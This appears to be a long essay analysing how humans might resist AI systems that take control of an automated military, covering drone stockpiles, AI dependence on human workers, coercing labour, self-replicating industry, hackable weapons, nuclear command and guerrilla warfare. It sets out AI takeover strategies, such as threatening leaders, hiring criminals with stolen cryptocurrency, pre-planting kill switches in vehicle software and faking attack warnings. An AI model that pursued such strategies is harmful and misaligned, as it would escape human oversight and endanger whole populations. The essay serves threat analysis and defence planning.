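AI systems that chose when to defect could do it with full warehouses. Their endurance would then depend on three numbers:

endurance = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply)

The example below gives a force 900,000 small drones and starts from Ukraine's monthly use.

| What happens | Monthly use | Monthly supply | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production stops | 300,000 | 0 | 3 months |
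| Half of production continues | 300,000 | 150,000 | 6 months |
| All production stops, and the force halves its attacks | 150,000 | 0 | 6 months |
| Half of production continues, and the force halves its attacks | 150,000 | 150,000 | No limit |

A strike that stops only half of production can therefore fail completely if the force fights less. Real stocks could also be much larger. Ukraine plans to make 7 million drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Its top commander expects Russia to build 7.3 million first-person-view drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). An army that stored 7 million drones could fight at Ukraine's rate for almost two years.

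Armies at war rarely build up that much. UNITED24 Media puts Russia's stock of conventional long-range drones at about 10,000. Re:Russia (2026) calculated that Russia launches 240 a day and cites an estimate that it builds about 250 a day, so production barely keeps up with launches. If production stopped, 10,000 drones would last about six weeks at that rate, or four weeks at the rate of one week in May, when Russia launched 2,500. A force that defected in peacetime, after years of buying, would be much better supplied.

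Stockpiled weapons also lose value as the enemy adapts. By May, Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, and Russia's attacks declined. Russia then switched to jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to intercept a smaller share, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). An army cut off from its factories could change its software and tactics, but it could not have switched to jet-powered drones. People would need working factories of their own to exploit that weakness.

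### Why an AI might need its workers alive

AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone on Earth today, as in a well-known image of AI takeover, would probably doom itself. It would lose the workers who keep the power grid running and the people who make its chips. Only a few companies handle each step of the chip supply chain, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

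The essay considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but without testing it could not be sure, and would be risking its future on skills it had never used. It might test them first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice a hidden motive. It could enslave or persuade the necessary workers, but they live all over the world, and it would need nearly all of them. An AI might also not care about its own survival. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would have less reason to seek power, although a murder-suicide would still be possible.

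One reader objected that the essay misses obvious partial solutions because it never considers these problems from the perspective of an AI trying to solve them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time and thought the useful question was how long.

An AI-operated army's dependence on human workers is a good reason to expect that it would not want to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would not rebel. It would have to defeat only one government, perhaps within months, and most of its chips would still be working years later. It could also spare the engineers, and its need for them would even give it a motive to capture chip factories and power stations with the staff alive and inside.

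### A robot economy in plain sight

A related argument assumes that microscopic self-replicating machines are impossible, so an AI that wanted to do without people would have to build an ordinary robot economy. It would probably begin by taking over one country through human front men. Robots would then build more robots until the robot economy was about as large as today's world economy. Chip factories would be the hardest part to build. Construction might take around a year, though this figure is the author's guess. During that time, other countries could see the factories being built and attack them, and the AI would still depend on a few data centres and a steady supply of power.

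Denain and Rivière's figures support the claim about visibility. Factories for 10 million humanoids a year would cover about 10 square kilometres, 20 times the area of Tesla's Texas plant. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gears for robot joints now limits world output to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. A one-year timeline therefore looks very optimistic for an AI that started with nothing, even if its robots helped build the factories.

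But people might approve of a robot economy as it was being built. Companies would buy factories and data centres maintained by robots because they would be cheaper to run, and governments would want automated arms production for the reasons Shulman gives. People would be unlikely to bomb robot factories that their own defence ministry had ordered. By the time AI-operated forces stopped obeying, much of the robot economy could already exist, with those forces guarding it.

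Civilian robots could add to a defected army's workforce. Wheeled robots are the largest group today, but they are no threat as labour because most of the 33 million built in 2025 were vacuum cleaners. Vermeer and colleagues recommend keeping robots specialised and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. A warehouse robot that can only move boxes is much less useful to a defected army than a humanoid that can also repair a truck.

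### Paying, deceiving and forcing people to work

A boycott also requires people to keep refusing. Shulman told Patel that AI systems could steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people online, including criminals, who might never learn who they were working for. They could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in exchange for workers and factory sites, or threaten individual leaders with assassination. He compared this to the fall of the Aztec empire, where a small Spanish force with better weapons attracted local allies who did most of the fighting. The Spanish later subjugated those allies too.

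An armed force that holds territory can use simpler methods, such as guarding a factory and shooting anyone who leaves, or withholding food from a town until the mechanics return to work. Nazi Germany kept its war industry going with millions of forced labourers. Such workers can work slowly or damage what they build, but AI systems could watch every one of them by camera, which no human occupier would have the resources to do.

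In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss how many people an AI would have to control. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, too many to coerce in secret. If automation reduced the number to thousands or hundreds, prisoners or willing helpers might be enough. The workers might not need training, because AI systems could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough, because the jobs are scattered across mines, forests and cable ducts worldwide.

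A defected army could operate with far fewer people than Cotra's tens of millions. In a war of a few months, it would need only enough repair, fuel and ammunition to keep its machines running, and would not have to sustain the chip industry. Coercing that smaller workforce could therefore defeat a boycott long before AI systems could survive without humanity.

Strikers would also be in danger, because the force might take revenge on them or their families. If they refused only military work, the rest of the country could carry on much as before. A general strike would put more pressure on the force, but if power, water and food workers joined, it could harm cities as much as a blackout.

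### A seed that could rebuild industry

Shulman describes one way AI systems could stop needing human workers. They might build a "seed", a remote facility with enough equipment to make tools, then use those tools to make better ones until they had rebuilt industry. The facility would resemble a very flexible 3D printer. Its products could be worse than those of today's specialised factories, as long as it made new parts faster than old ones wore out.

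In a hypothetical example, a seed has 1,000 robots and 50 wear out each month. The seed grows by 10 robots a month if it builds 60, but shrinks by 10 and eventually fails if it builds only 40. The robots' durability therefore matters as much as their skill. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. A seed with 1,000 of those would need about 1,000 repairs a week to maintain its size.

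A working seed would make a boycott pointless. It would also remove the restraint that AI Impacts describes, since AI systems with a few hidden seeds could destroy the rest of the world's industry, and the people in it, and still recover. But Shulman calls the seed an extreme technological demand. With present technology it would have to be very large, and a small one would need inventions that AI systems have not yet made. He also thinks dependence on global supply chains would constrain AI systems that revealed themselves early, though not those that stayed hidden.

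### When delay stops helping humans

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined an AI population as completely self-sufficient if the AI systems and their chips, power plants, factories and robots could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. An AI population with the knowledge to run a power station would not qualify if people still did the physical work there, because it might lose power before it could build the robots it needed.

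Until the AI force is self-sufficient, waiting helps people in one respect, because the force's stocks fall and its machines break while people can go on making and repairing things. Once it is self-sufficient, its robots and factories can multiply during a siege, and waiting makes it stronger. The force doesn't have to be self-sufficient when it defects, as long as it becomes so before its stocks run out. If it has supplies for 12 months and needs another three years to become self-sufficient, people gain by waiting, provided they can survive the 12 months and it doesn't capture enough workers to keep itself supplied. If it needs only six months, people have to stop it within that time.

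Cotra thinks complete self-sufficiency could come within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

| Point of dispute | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| What holds robots back | Mostly their intelligence | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| Unwritten knowledge in chip factories | AI can train on the tasks or learn by trial and error | Restarting the factories without their staff might take decades |
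| Economic incentives | Huge demand for chips rewards automation | Keeping a person for the last 1 percent of a job is often cheaper |

Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on delivery robots and driverless taxis, which seemed ready for wide use years before they spread. Those businesses had to make a profit and satisfy regulators. AI systems at war could ignore both and use robots no customer would buy, so his examples probably overstate the delay. His point about repairs still applies, because robots that break every week would be a burden in wartime too.

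The number of robots would not rule out Cotra's date. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand at the end of 2027 could plausibly raise production of humanoid robots to 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, three more years would add 30 million robots, comparable to the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess. This figure excludes any help from robots in building more robots, but the comparison assumes that each robot could do a person's job and would last for years.

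Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how much the AI systems still depend on the few remaining human workers. She would like someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI and count the workers at each step. Without that count, people might have to try cutting off a defected force's supplies to find out whether they still could.

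## Human-crewed, older and non-networked weapons

A boycott takes months to work, and during those months people would have to fight with whatever weapons they still controlled. The most dependable would be non-networked weapons, which people can aim and fire without any data link or remotely updated software. Many older weapons, designed before networked software became standard, fit this description, though armies keep fitting them with new computers. These weapons would almost certainly still fire after a defection, but it is much less certain that their crews could survive among large numbers of drones long enough to make a difference.

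### What each weapon needs to work

| Class | Examples | What defected AI systems could do to it | What its users would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms and older artillery | Rifles, mortars, guns with optical sights | Nothing to the weapon itself, but they could seize the depots | Ammunition, trained crews, transport |
| Vehicles and aircraft with closed software | Modern trucks, tanks, many aircraft | Lock them through earlier tampering; withhold parts and repair tools | Fuel, parts, mechanics |
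| Systems that rely on networks, satellite positioning or remote maintenance | F-35 fighters, satellite-guided shells, linked air defences | Cut them off, or send them false targets and positions | A network that people can trust |

Small arms are by far the most plentiful of these weapons. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that at the end of 2017 the world's armies held about 133 million firearms and civilians held about 857 million, nearly half of them in the United States. Software can't switch these off. But a rifle is no use against a data centre behind air defences, and it needs ammunition that the defected forces may be guarding.

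Older heavy weapons are scarcer, and war uses them up quickly. After 2022 Russia took thousands of Soviet tanks and guns out of storage, including tanks designed in the 1940s and 1950s. By 2025, analysts who counted vehicles in satellite images thought most of what remained was in poor condition. A country that scrapped its old equipment after the Cold War would have no such reserve.

Future stocks may be even smaller. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* discusses what weapons American soldiers would have if a front rank of machines lost a battle. It says the services probably would not pay to maintain both digital and analogue fleets, and predicts that most of the money would go to autonomous or "optionally manned" vehicles. The article is about war with a foreign enemy, but the same purchasing decisions would determine what weapons people had left after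 a defection.

Weapons of an old design can still depend on new digital systems. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952, and the US Air Force is now giving it digitally controlled engines, a new radar and new communications. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Air Force plans to order the new engines for 69 percent of the fleet before the full operational tests, due in fiscal year 2032. The F-15EX fighter, a recent version of a 1970s aircraft, has computerised flight controls that the original did not have.

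Closed software, which the user cannot inspect or change, is the main worry with vehicles. An engine that relies on a control computer won't run if the software disables it. AI systems that had written or distributed the software could have set this up in advance. They might also wait for vehicles to break down, since mechanics often need the manufacturer's diagnostic equipment to find a fault and parts from its factory to fix it.

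Systems in the third class can fail even when the weapon itself is in working order. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later because of Russian jamming. In 2025 some European politicians worried that the United States could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold their countries. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, but its owners could not fly it for long without American software updates and spare parts.

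Close connections between systems also spread accidental faults. According to Responsible Statecraft, an F-35 that was not under attack crashed in South Carolina in 2023 after an "electrical event" knocked out its radios, transponder, navigation and helmet display together.

### What official testers found

US auditors have described how easily a skilled attacker can get into modern weapons. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and reported that nearly all the major weapons under development had flaws an enemy could use to stop them from working as intended. Two testers got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

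The operators often did not realize that testers were attacking their systems. One team repeatedly rebooted a weapon, but the crew did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the crew had learned to ignore it because it was always red. A military might therefore overlook early signs of a defection, even when its equipment had recorded them.

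The testers used fairly simple tools and usually had only days or weeks. AI systems planning a defection might have years, and they would start with inside access. GAO describes one weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people near it. Software that already helps maintain a weapon has an insider's access.

More recent results are better, though still poor. In fiscal year 2025 DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand the threats they are likely to face, compared with 40 of 132 (30 percent) over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. Weakness to cyberattack was the main reason for the failures in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts at DOT&E since May 2025 have limited how widely and deeply the office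 can check new weapons.

A weapon kept off the internet is not necessarily isolated, because radio and radar receivers also let signals in. Several officials nonetheless told GAO that their systems were safe because they had no direct internet connection. DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks sent by radio seriously disrupted missions in fiscal year 2023. A government that wanted a reserve of trustworthy weapons would have to check every way that information can enter them, including maintenance laptops and the chips in spare parts.

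The GAO findings cover one country's weapons while they were still in development, and the makers may have fixed the flaws before delivery. The findings still suggest that people should assume AI systems could take over or disable a networked weapon unless somebody has shown otherwise.

### Nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the most powerful weapons people would probably keep, because governments have kept humans in charge of them. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, points out that American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 never to let AI start a launch. He thinks politics is a stronger safeguard than either, because no leader wants to hand over the most important decision of their life, and authoritarian leaders are the least willing to do so. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related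 requests from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

In most published descriptions of nuclear control, several people have to act before a weapon can fire. Pairs of officers in underground centres control American land-based missiles. The two officers must receive a valid order and act together, and a second crew must normally agree. The centres communicate with the missiles over dedicated buried cables. Submarines and bombers have their own crews. Britain goes further in preparing for a broken chain of command. Each of its missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

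Old technology adds some isolation. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to its nuclear forces. The Minuteman III missiles entered service in 1970, and the Air Force plans to replace them with Sentinel, a new missile with modern, digital launch centres and communications. The new equipment should be more reliable and easier to maintain, and it can have better encryption. But it will contain far more software, and AI systems may write or check some of it. The B-52, which carries nuclear weapons, is also getting modern digital equipment.

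Even when humans control the launch, a legitimate order may not reach them. Leaders learn of an attack through satellites, radars and computers, and send their decision over other networks. AI systems that had taken over those networks might be unable to launch anything, but could still delay a real order or show leaders an attack that wasn't happening. Singer writes that leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to assess an incoming strike, and that new hypersonic missiles can cut this to less than ten, which leaves little time to check a warning by other means.

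The AI side could also try to find and destroy the weapons. Shulman told Patel that better analysis of sensor data might reveal the locations of all of a country's missile submarines and of the trucks carrying its mobile missiles. Both depend on staying hidden, which is why India and Pakistan move some of their weapons around.

AI could help find the trucks because it could study pictures of a whole country taken every few minutes, which would be too many for any staff of human analysts. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 kilometres per hour and a satellite photographs it once every two hours. By the next pass it could be anywhere within 100 kilometres, an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. If drones and satellites together photographed the area every five minutes, the launcher could have gone only about 4 kilometres between pictures, and the search area would shrink to about 55 square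 kilometres. Roads would narrow it further.

The 2026 war with Iran partly tested whether human crews can keep using hidden weapons against a military aided by AI. Singer describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead found them. Iran still launched thousands, so the American search was far from complete, even with AI.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and light, and nobody has publicly shown that AI can track them all. Unlike a foreign enemy, however, a defected force might already have its own navy's records and sensors. It would still need ships, aircraft or missiles able to attack any submarine it found.

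Even securely held nuclear weapons would be of little use against an army spread among the country's own towns. They might deter the AI side from the worst attacks, which is a form of bargaining, but people would have to rely on conventional forces for the fighting.

### Crews, supplies and orders

Older weapons are useless without people who know how to fire them, and militaries lose old skills when computers take them over. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Artillery crews can calculate a shot without a computer, but only if they have practised and have printed tables and maps. A force that had been largely automated for ten years might have plenty of older weapons but very few soldiers who could use them well.

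Supply would probably limit heavy weapons first. In an invented example, a battalion with 18 howitzers fires 100 shells per gun per day. Each shell with its charge weighs 50 kilograms, so the battalion needs 90 tonnes of ammunition a day. An infantry company of 120 people needs 10 kilograms of food, water and ammunition per person, or 1.2 tonnes a day.

| | Needed per day | Ten-tonne trucks | Loads of 25 kilograms carried on foot |
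|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer battalion | 90 tonnes | 9 | 3,600 |
| Infantry company | 1.2 tonnes | 1 | 48 |

If drones closed the roads, the infantry could keep fighting for a while, but the artillery would soon run out of shells. Drones have already closed roads on a smaller scale. ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction* reports that in July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that Ukrainian soldiers had to bring up supplies on foot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that hijacked self-driving cars and locomotives could block highways and railways, although they were considering an attack on American ports, not a mutiny.

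Commanders would also have to send orders without radios that AI systems could overhear, locate or imitate. Soldiers in Ukraine still use Soviet field telephones, which run over a wire and give off almost no signal. But shelling cuts the wire, and laying it takes time. Messengers can go anywhere and carry a signed paper order, which is some protection against forged voices, but they are slow. A motorcyclist averaging 40 kilometres per hour takes 90 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, so a commander at that distance would wait three hours for the answer to a question.

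Singer cites a military analysis that called the fighting over Iran a "90-second war", because finding and striking a target took about that long. An opponent working at this speed could find and strike 120 targets in three hours, one after another. Human units would have to work mostly from plans agreed in advance, with junior officers free to change them.

### The Millennium Challenge exercise

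The best-known test of a force that avoided electronic links was Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that cost the US military about $250 million. It combined computer simulation with live exercises by thousands of troops. The American side, called Blue, had advanced sensors and networks. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, which represented a poorer country on the Persian Gulf.

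Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his communications, so he largely stopped using them. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger, launched aircraft with light signals instead of radio, and hid instructions in mosques' calls to prayer. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first. Massed cruise missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defences while small boats closed in, and the simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, about 20,000 people might have died.

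The organisers then refloated the ships and continued. They told Red to switch on some of its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and barred it from attacking some arriving troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander and complained that the organisers had scripted the result. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, denied this at the time and said it had to restart the game because thousands of live troops were waiting to train. In a later report, it conceded that it had eventually restricted Red so much that the outcome was scripted.

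The opening attack is disputed too. Defenders of the exercise have argued that peacetime rules put the simulated fleet closer to shore than a real commander would have sailed. Some critics also claim that the simulation delivered the messengers' orders instantly and let small boats carry missiles too heavy for them. If the claim about the messengers is right, the game left out delay, the main drawback of avoiding radios.

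The first strike is probably the most useful part of Millennium Challenge for people facing a defected army. Red could do without fast communications because it had made its plan beforehand, chose the moment and needed to coordinate only once. A human force might manage one such surprise against a base or a data centre. After that it would have to react to events by messenger, which the exercise hardly tested. Blue's staff were also human and did not expect to lose, whereas AI systems would have read about the exercise and could assign a camera to every motorcyclist on a road.

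### How drones have changed the odds

Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine, though estimates of the share differ. Latvian intelligence put it at 70 to 80 percent on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine attributed 96 percent of 35,351 Russian casualties in March to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers 'record' soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026). Fedorov, then the defence minister, said the military had video of every strike it counted. This method probably misses many artillery casualties because shells, unlike drones, don't film their own attacks, so the Latvian range looks more reliable.

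Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October (Rushton 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Ukraine used roughly 2 to 3 million drones in that time, or seven to ten per casualty. Many of those drones were aimed at vehicles or buildings, so the number needed to hit a soldier may be lower. At the unadjusted rate, the stock of 900,000 small drones imagined in the section on labour would kill or wound roughly 90,000 to 130,000 people, and a stock of 7 million could destroy almost any army in the world.

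Russian tactics have made the figure worse. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost a record 2,980 troops on 8 November. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps attributes such losses partly to orders that set a deadline for capturing a place, which prevent junior commanders from calling off a failing attack (Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*). A human force that stayed hidden and avoided frontal assaults would lose fewer people per drone, but it would have more trouble retaking a data centre or a power station.

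Wounded soldiers are less likely to survive, because drones also attack the people who come to fetch them. ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, cites a study in which deaths rose from 30 to 56 percent of Russian losses, or about 12 killed for every 10 wounded. Earlier in the war, the ratio was the traditional one killed for every three wounded. The figures come from one side in the war, but the explanation is plausible.

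Machines have also begun to attack without soldiers beside them. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three flying drones and two ground robots, armed with heavy machine guns, killed a five-man Russian squad that was hiding in buildings north of Dobropillia and had expected to hear troops approaching. Ukraine has also used heavy drones to drop ground robots behind Russian lines (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*).

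Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated a larger attack by 28 armed ground robots. He adds that Ukraine is building tens of thousands of such robots and that the next 28 might get through. People were still steering the machines in the attack near Dobropillia. In a defected force, AI systems would have to steer them, and would probably do it worse at first with 2026 technology, but they could run thousands of such attacks without training any pilots.

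Axe's example is mildly encouraging for humans because cheap drones stopped the robots, and people can fly such drones by hand, steer them through a fibre-optic cable and assemble them in small workshops. Their link to a pilot means they are not strictly non-networked, but no outside computer has to approve the flight. They are probably the most useful weapon a human force could build quickly after a defection, if it could find motors, batteries and chips whose software it trusted.

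### Nets, guns, microwaves and weather

Both armies in Ukraine hang nets over important roads to catch small drones before they reach a vehicle. Nets are cheap and contain no software, but they protect only the place they cover, and an attacker can cut or burn a hole and send the next drone through. Soldiers also carry shotguns to shoot at drones, and Ukrainian crews have used Maxim machine guns, a design more than a century old. Guns work best against one or two drones at close range, and a crew doesn't have time to shoot down ten that arrive together.

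Interceptor drones reach further, but they need radar or other sensors to find their targets. Microwave weapons can overload the electronics of many drones at once, including jam-resistant fibre-optic models. The American company Epirus said its Leonidas system brought down 49 drones with a single pulse in a demonstration in August 2025. Leonidas has a short range and costs far more than a net. It also relies on modern electronics and software, so it might stop responding to human commands too.

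Bad weather gives some protection from drones without any equipment. When Russia attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November, the number of Russian troops hit by Ukraine's drone forces fell by more than a third, from 688 the day before to 437, though the attack should have exposed more soldiers (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). Fog also makes hits harder to film, so the real fall may have been smaller. Thermal cameras and radar can see through some weather, but they are expensive to fit to every drone.

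Together these defences could keep some human units alive and some roads open, but none would protect a large force crossing open ground for days. If only some of the machines defected, this limit may not matter much, because loyal drones and human pilots could fight alongside the infantry. If nearly all of them defected, people would probably have to stop trying to defeat them in open battle and operate in small, scattered groups.

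### The guerrilla argument

Patel made the hopeful case to Shulman that better technology doesn't decide every war. The Taliban fought the United States with rifles of a type five or six decades old, and the Viet Cong were also poor and badly equipped. Both lost far more people than the Americans did but outlasted them.

Shulman replied that in both wars American technology could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress an insurgency under the ethical, legal and reputational limits the occupiers accepted. AI forces might accept no such limits, and he expects them to be "overwhelmingly strong" at the police work that defeated the Americans. Billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems could listen to everyone. Satellites and other sensors could find people without phones. He concluded that insurgency is not a way to avoid an AI takeover and that people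 would have to stop one much earlier.

Patel added that occupiers usually show restraint because they want a living population to tax or employ, and that AI systems might not want one. However, an AI army that defected before it could sustain itself would still need human workers, which would restrain it too.

The historical evidence on restraint is mixed. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan in the 1980s with much less concern for civilians than the Americans later showed. Estimates of the Afghan dead run from about half a million to 2 million, and the Soviet army still left without winning. But after 1945 the Soviet Union largely crushed armed resistance in the Baltic countries within about a decade, through mass deportations and networks of informers. Brutality seems to work best when the stronger side also knows who its enemies are, so the second half of Shulman's reply matters more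 than the first.

An early attempt to win with sensors had poor results. From the late 1960s the United States dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, and computers in Thailand used the signals to direct bombers. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks than American analysts believed North Vietnam had, yet supplies kept arriving. Modern cameras and AI are far better at telling a truck from a decoy, so this is weak evidence about what would happen now, but it shows that an army can badly misjudge how much its sensors detect.

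Shulman was also describing an AI that already controlled the territory and airspace, and to which the government had surrendered. A defected army in its first weeks might have none of these advantages. Its surveillance would depend on people keeping their phones charged, on a working phone network and on computers to process the data. All three are vulnerable to the attacks described in earlier sections.

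Watching everyone takes far more computing than planning a war. The table assumes that one H100 chip can follow 500 phone microphones at once, which is only a guess. The table starts with a force that holds one site as large as today's biggest.

| Chips destroyed at the site | H100-equivalents left | Copies of an 80-terabyte model | People it could listen to all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,475,000 | 1,475 | 737 million |
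| 90% | 147,500 | 147 | 74 million |
| 99% | 14,750 | 14 | 7.4 million |
| 99.9% | 1,475 | 1 | 740,000 |

The last two columns show different uses of the same chips, so the force could not do both at full scale. In a country of 74 million people, destroying 99 percent of the site would still leave 14 copies of the model to plan attacks, but the force could listen to at most a tenth of the population. Strikes on data centres might therefore help guerrillas more than they would help a conventional army. The estimate understates how many people the force could monitor if software on their phones picked out suspicious conversations and sent only those.

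A blackout or a phone shutdown would help them in the same way. Most phones run down within a day or two, and many mobile masts have only a few hours of battery power. The AI side would then have to rely on its own drones, satellites and cameras. These can easily find a vehicle or a campfire, but have more trouble finding a person in a crowded street, a cellar or a thick forest. They also rarely show what that person intends.

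Shulman's reply would be hard to rebut if the sensors and networks kept working. Guerrillas need to recruit, meet, eat and move weapons, and a force that could follow every person would catch them doing one of these. Leaving their phones at home would help only until the force noticed the gap in their location data.

The Taliban and the Viet Cong also had outside help that a human resistance might lack. The Taliban could shelter in Pakistan. The Viet Cong had the support of North Vietnam, which received weapons from China and the Soviet Union and won the war in 1975 with a regular army and tanks. A resistance would have a much better chance if a neighbouring country whose forces were still loyal gave it arms and refuge.

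A defected army, unlike the Americans, would also have no home to return to and no voters to tire of the war, so guerrillas could outlast it only by making it run out of machines, fuel or workers. They could help cause these shortages by attacking supply convoys and helping mechanics escape. They would have to succeed before the AI side became self-sufficient, and they would be trying to do it in small groups with rifles, under drone surveillance.

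## What the destruction would do to people

Several ways of stopping the machines would cut off the water, food and medicine that guerrillas in a city would need as much as everyone around them. These methods could cause anywhere from a few hundred early deaths after a short blackout to billions of deaths in the worst published estimates of nuclear war.

The harm to people could fall into three levels. In a severe disruption, essential services fail but fewer than one in a thousand of the people affected die. In a mass death, a larger share die. In a permanent collapse or extinction, the survivors never rebuild an industrial society, or nobody survives. The one-in-a-thousand threshold is arbitrary, and even a severe disruption could kill more than 300,000 people in a country of 340 million.

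### From the first hours to the first months

In the first hours of a blackout, trains and lifts stop, and people who rely on breathing machines at home have only battery power. Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Makeshift heating and lighting can also kill people through fumes or fires. These caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported from the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

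Many cities would lose running water within about a day, as pumps stopped and water towers drained. Sewage pumps would stop too, and untreated sewage could flow into rivers that supply drinking water to towns downstream.

Hospitals last longer because they have generators, but these need fuel and frequent repairs. A month after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The generators at the largest private children's hospital ran out of diesel several times a week (*Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*). Service stations need electricity to pump fuel, so a shortage can begin while their underground tanks are still full. Hospitals, drivers delivering food and crews repairing the grid then compete for the fuel that is available.

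Shops would run out of food within days. At a 2008 House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), a congressman asked whether the average city has a three-day supply of food. William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, replied that this was about what the commission had estimated.

Over the following months, many of the deaths come from illnesses people already had. After Hurricane Maria, patients lost the use of medical equipment and had nowhere cold to keep their medicines, according to *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared the six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease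 had risen, and the risk of dying of sepsis was 43 percent higher. About three-quarters of those who died after the storm were 65 or older.

### What past blackouts have cost

Official counts miss most of these deaths, because a doctor who certifies a death from a heart attack rarely mentions the power cut that contributed to it. Researchers estimate how many people would have died anyway and subtract that from the total number of deaths.

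| Case | Time without power | Estimated extra deaths | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 (range 28 to 300) | 3 to 4 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to about 4 days | 246 to 700 | 8 to 24 |
| Puerto Rico, from September 2017 | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 900 |
| Iraq, 1991 | Months | 47,000 to 111,000 | 2,600 to 6,200 |

In Spain the extra deaths showed up over the two days after the blackout, mostly among women aged 85 and over. Konstantinoudis and Riou detected no rise when they looked at the whole week, possibly because some very frail people had died only a few days early. They found no clear rise in Portugal. Spain's monitoring system gave a similar estimate of 147 extra deaths, but its range included zero (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*).

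The number of people a blackout kills can depend heavily on the weather, which was mild in Spain. In Texas, the emergency disconnections that saved the grid lasted for days in freezing temperatures. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds from hypothermia, while BuzzFeed News used death statistics to estimate about 700. A blackout in extreme heat could be deadlier, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Immediate Public Health and Emergency Response Planning* urges governments to prepare for a grid failure in a heatwave. A 2023 modelling study estimated that one in Phoenix, Arizona, would kill about 12,800 people, or 0.8 percent of the city's population.

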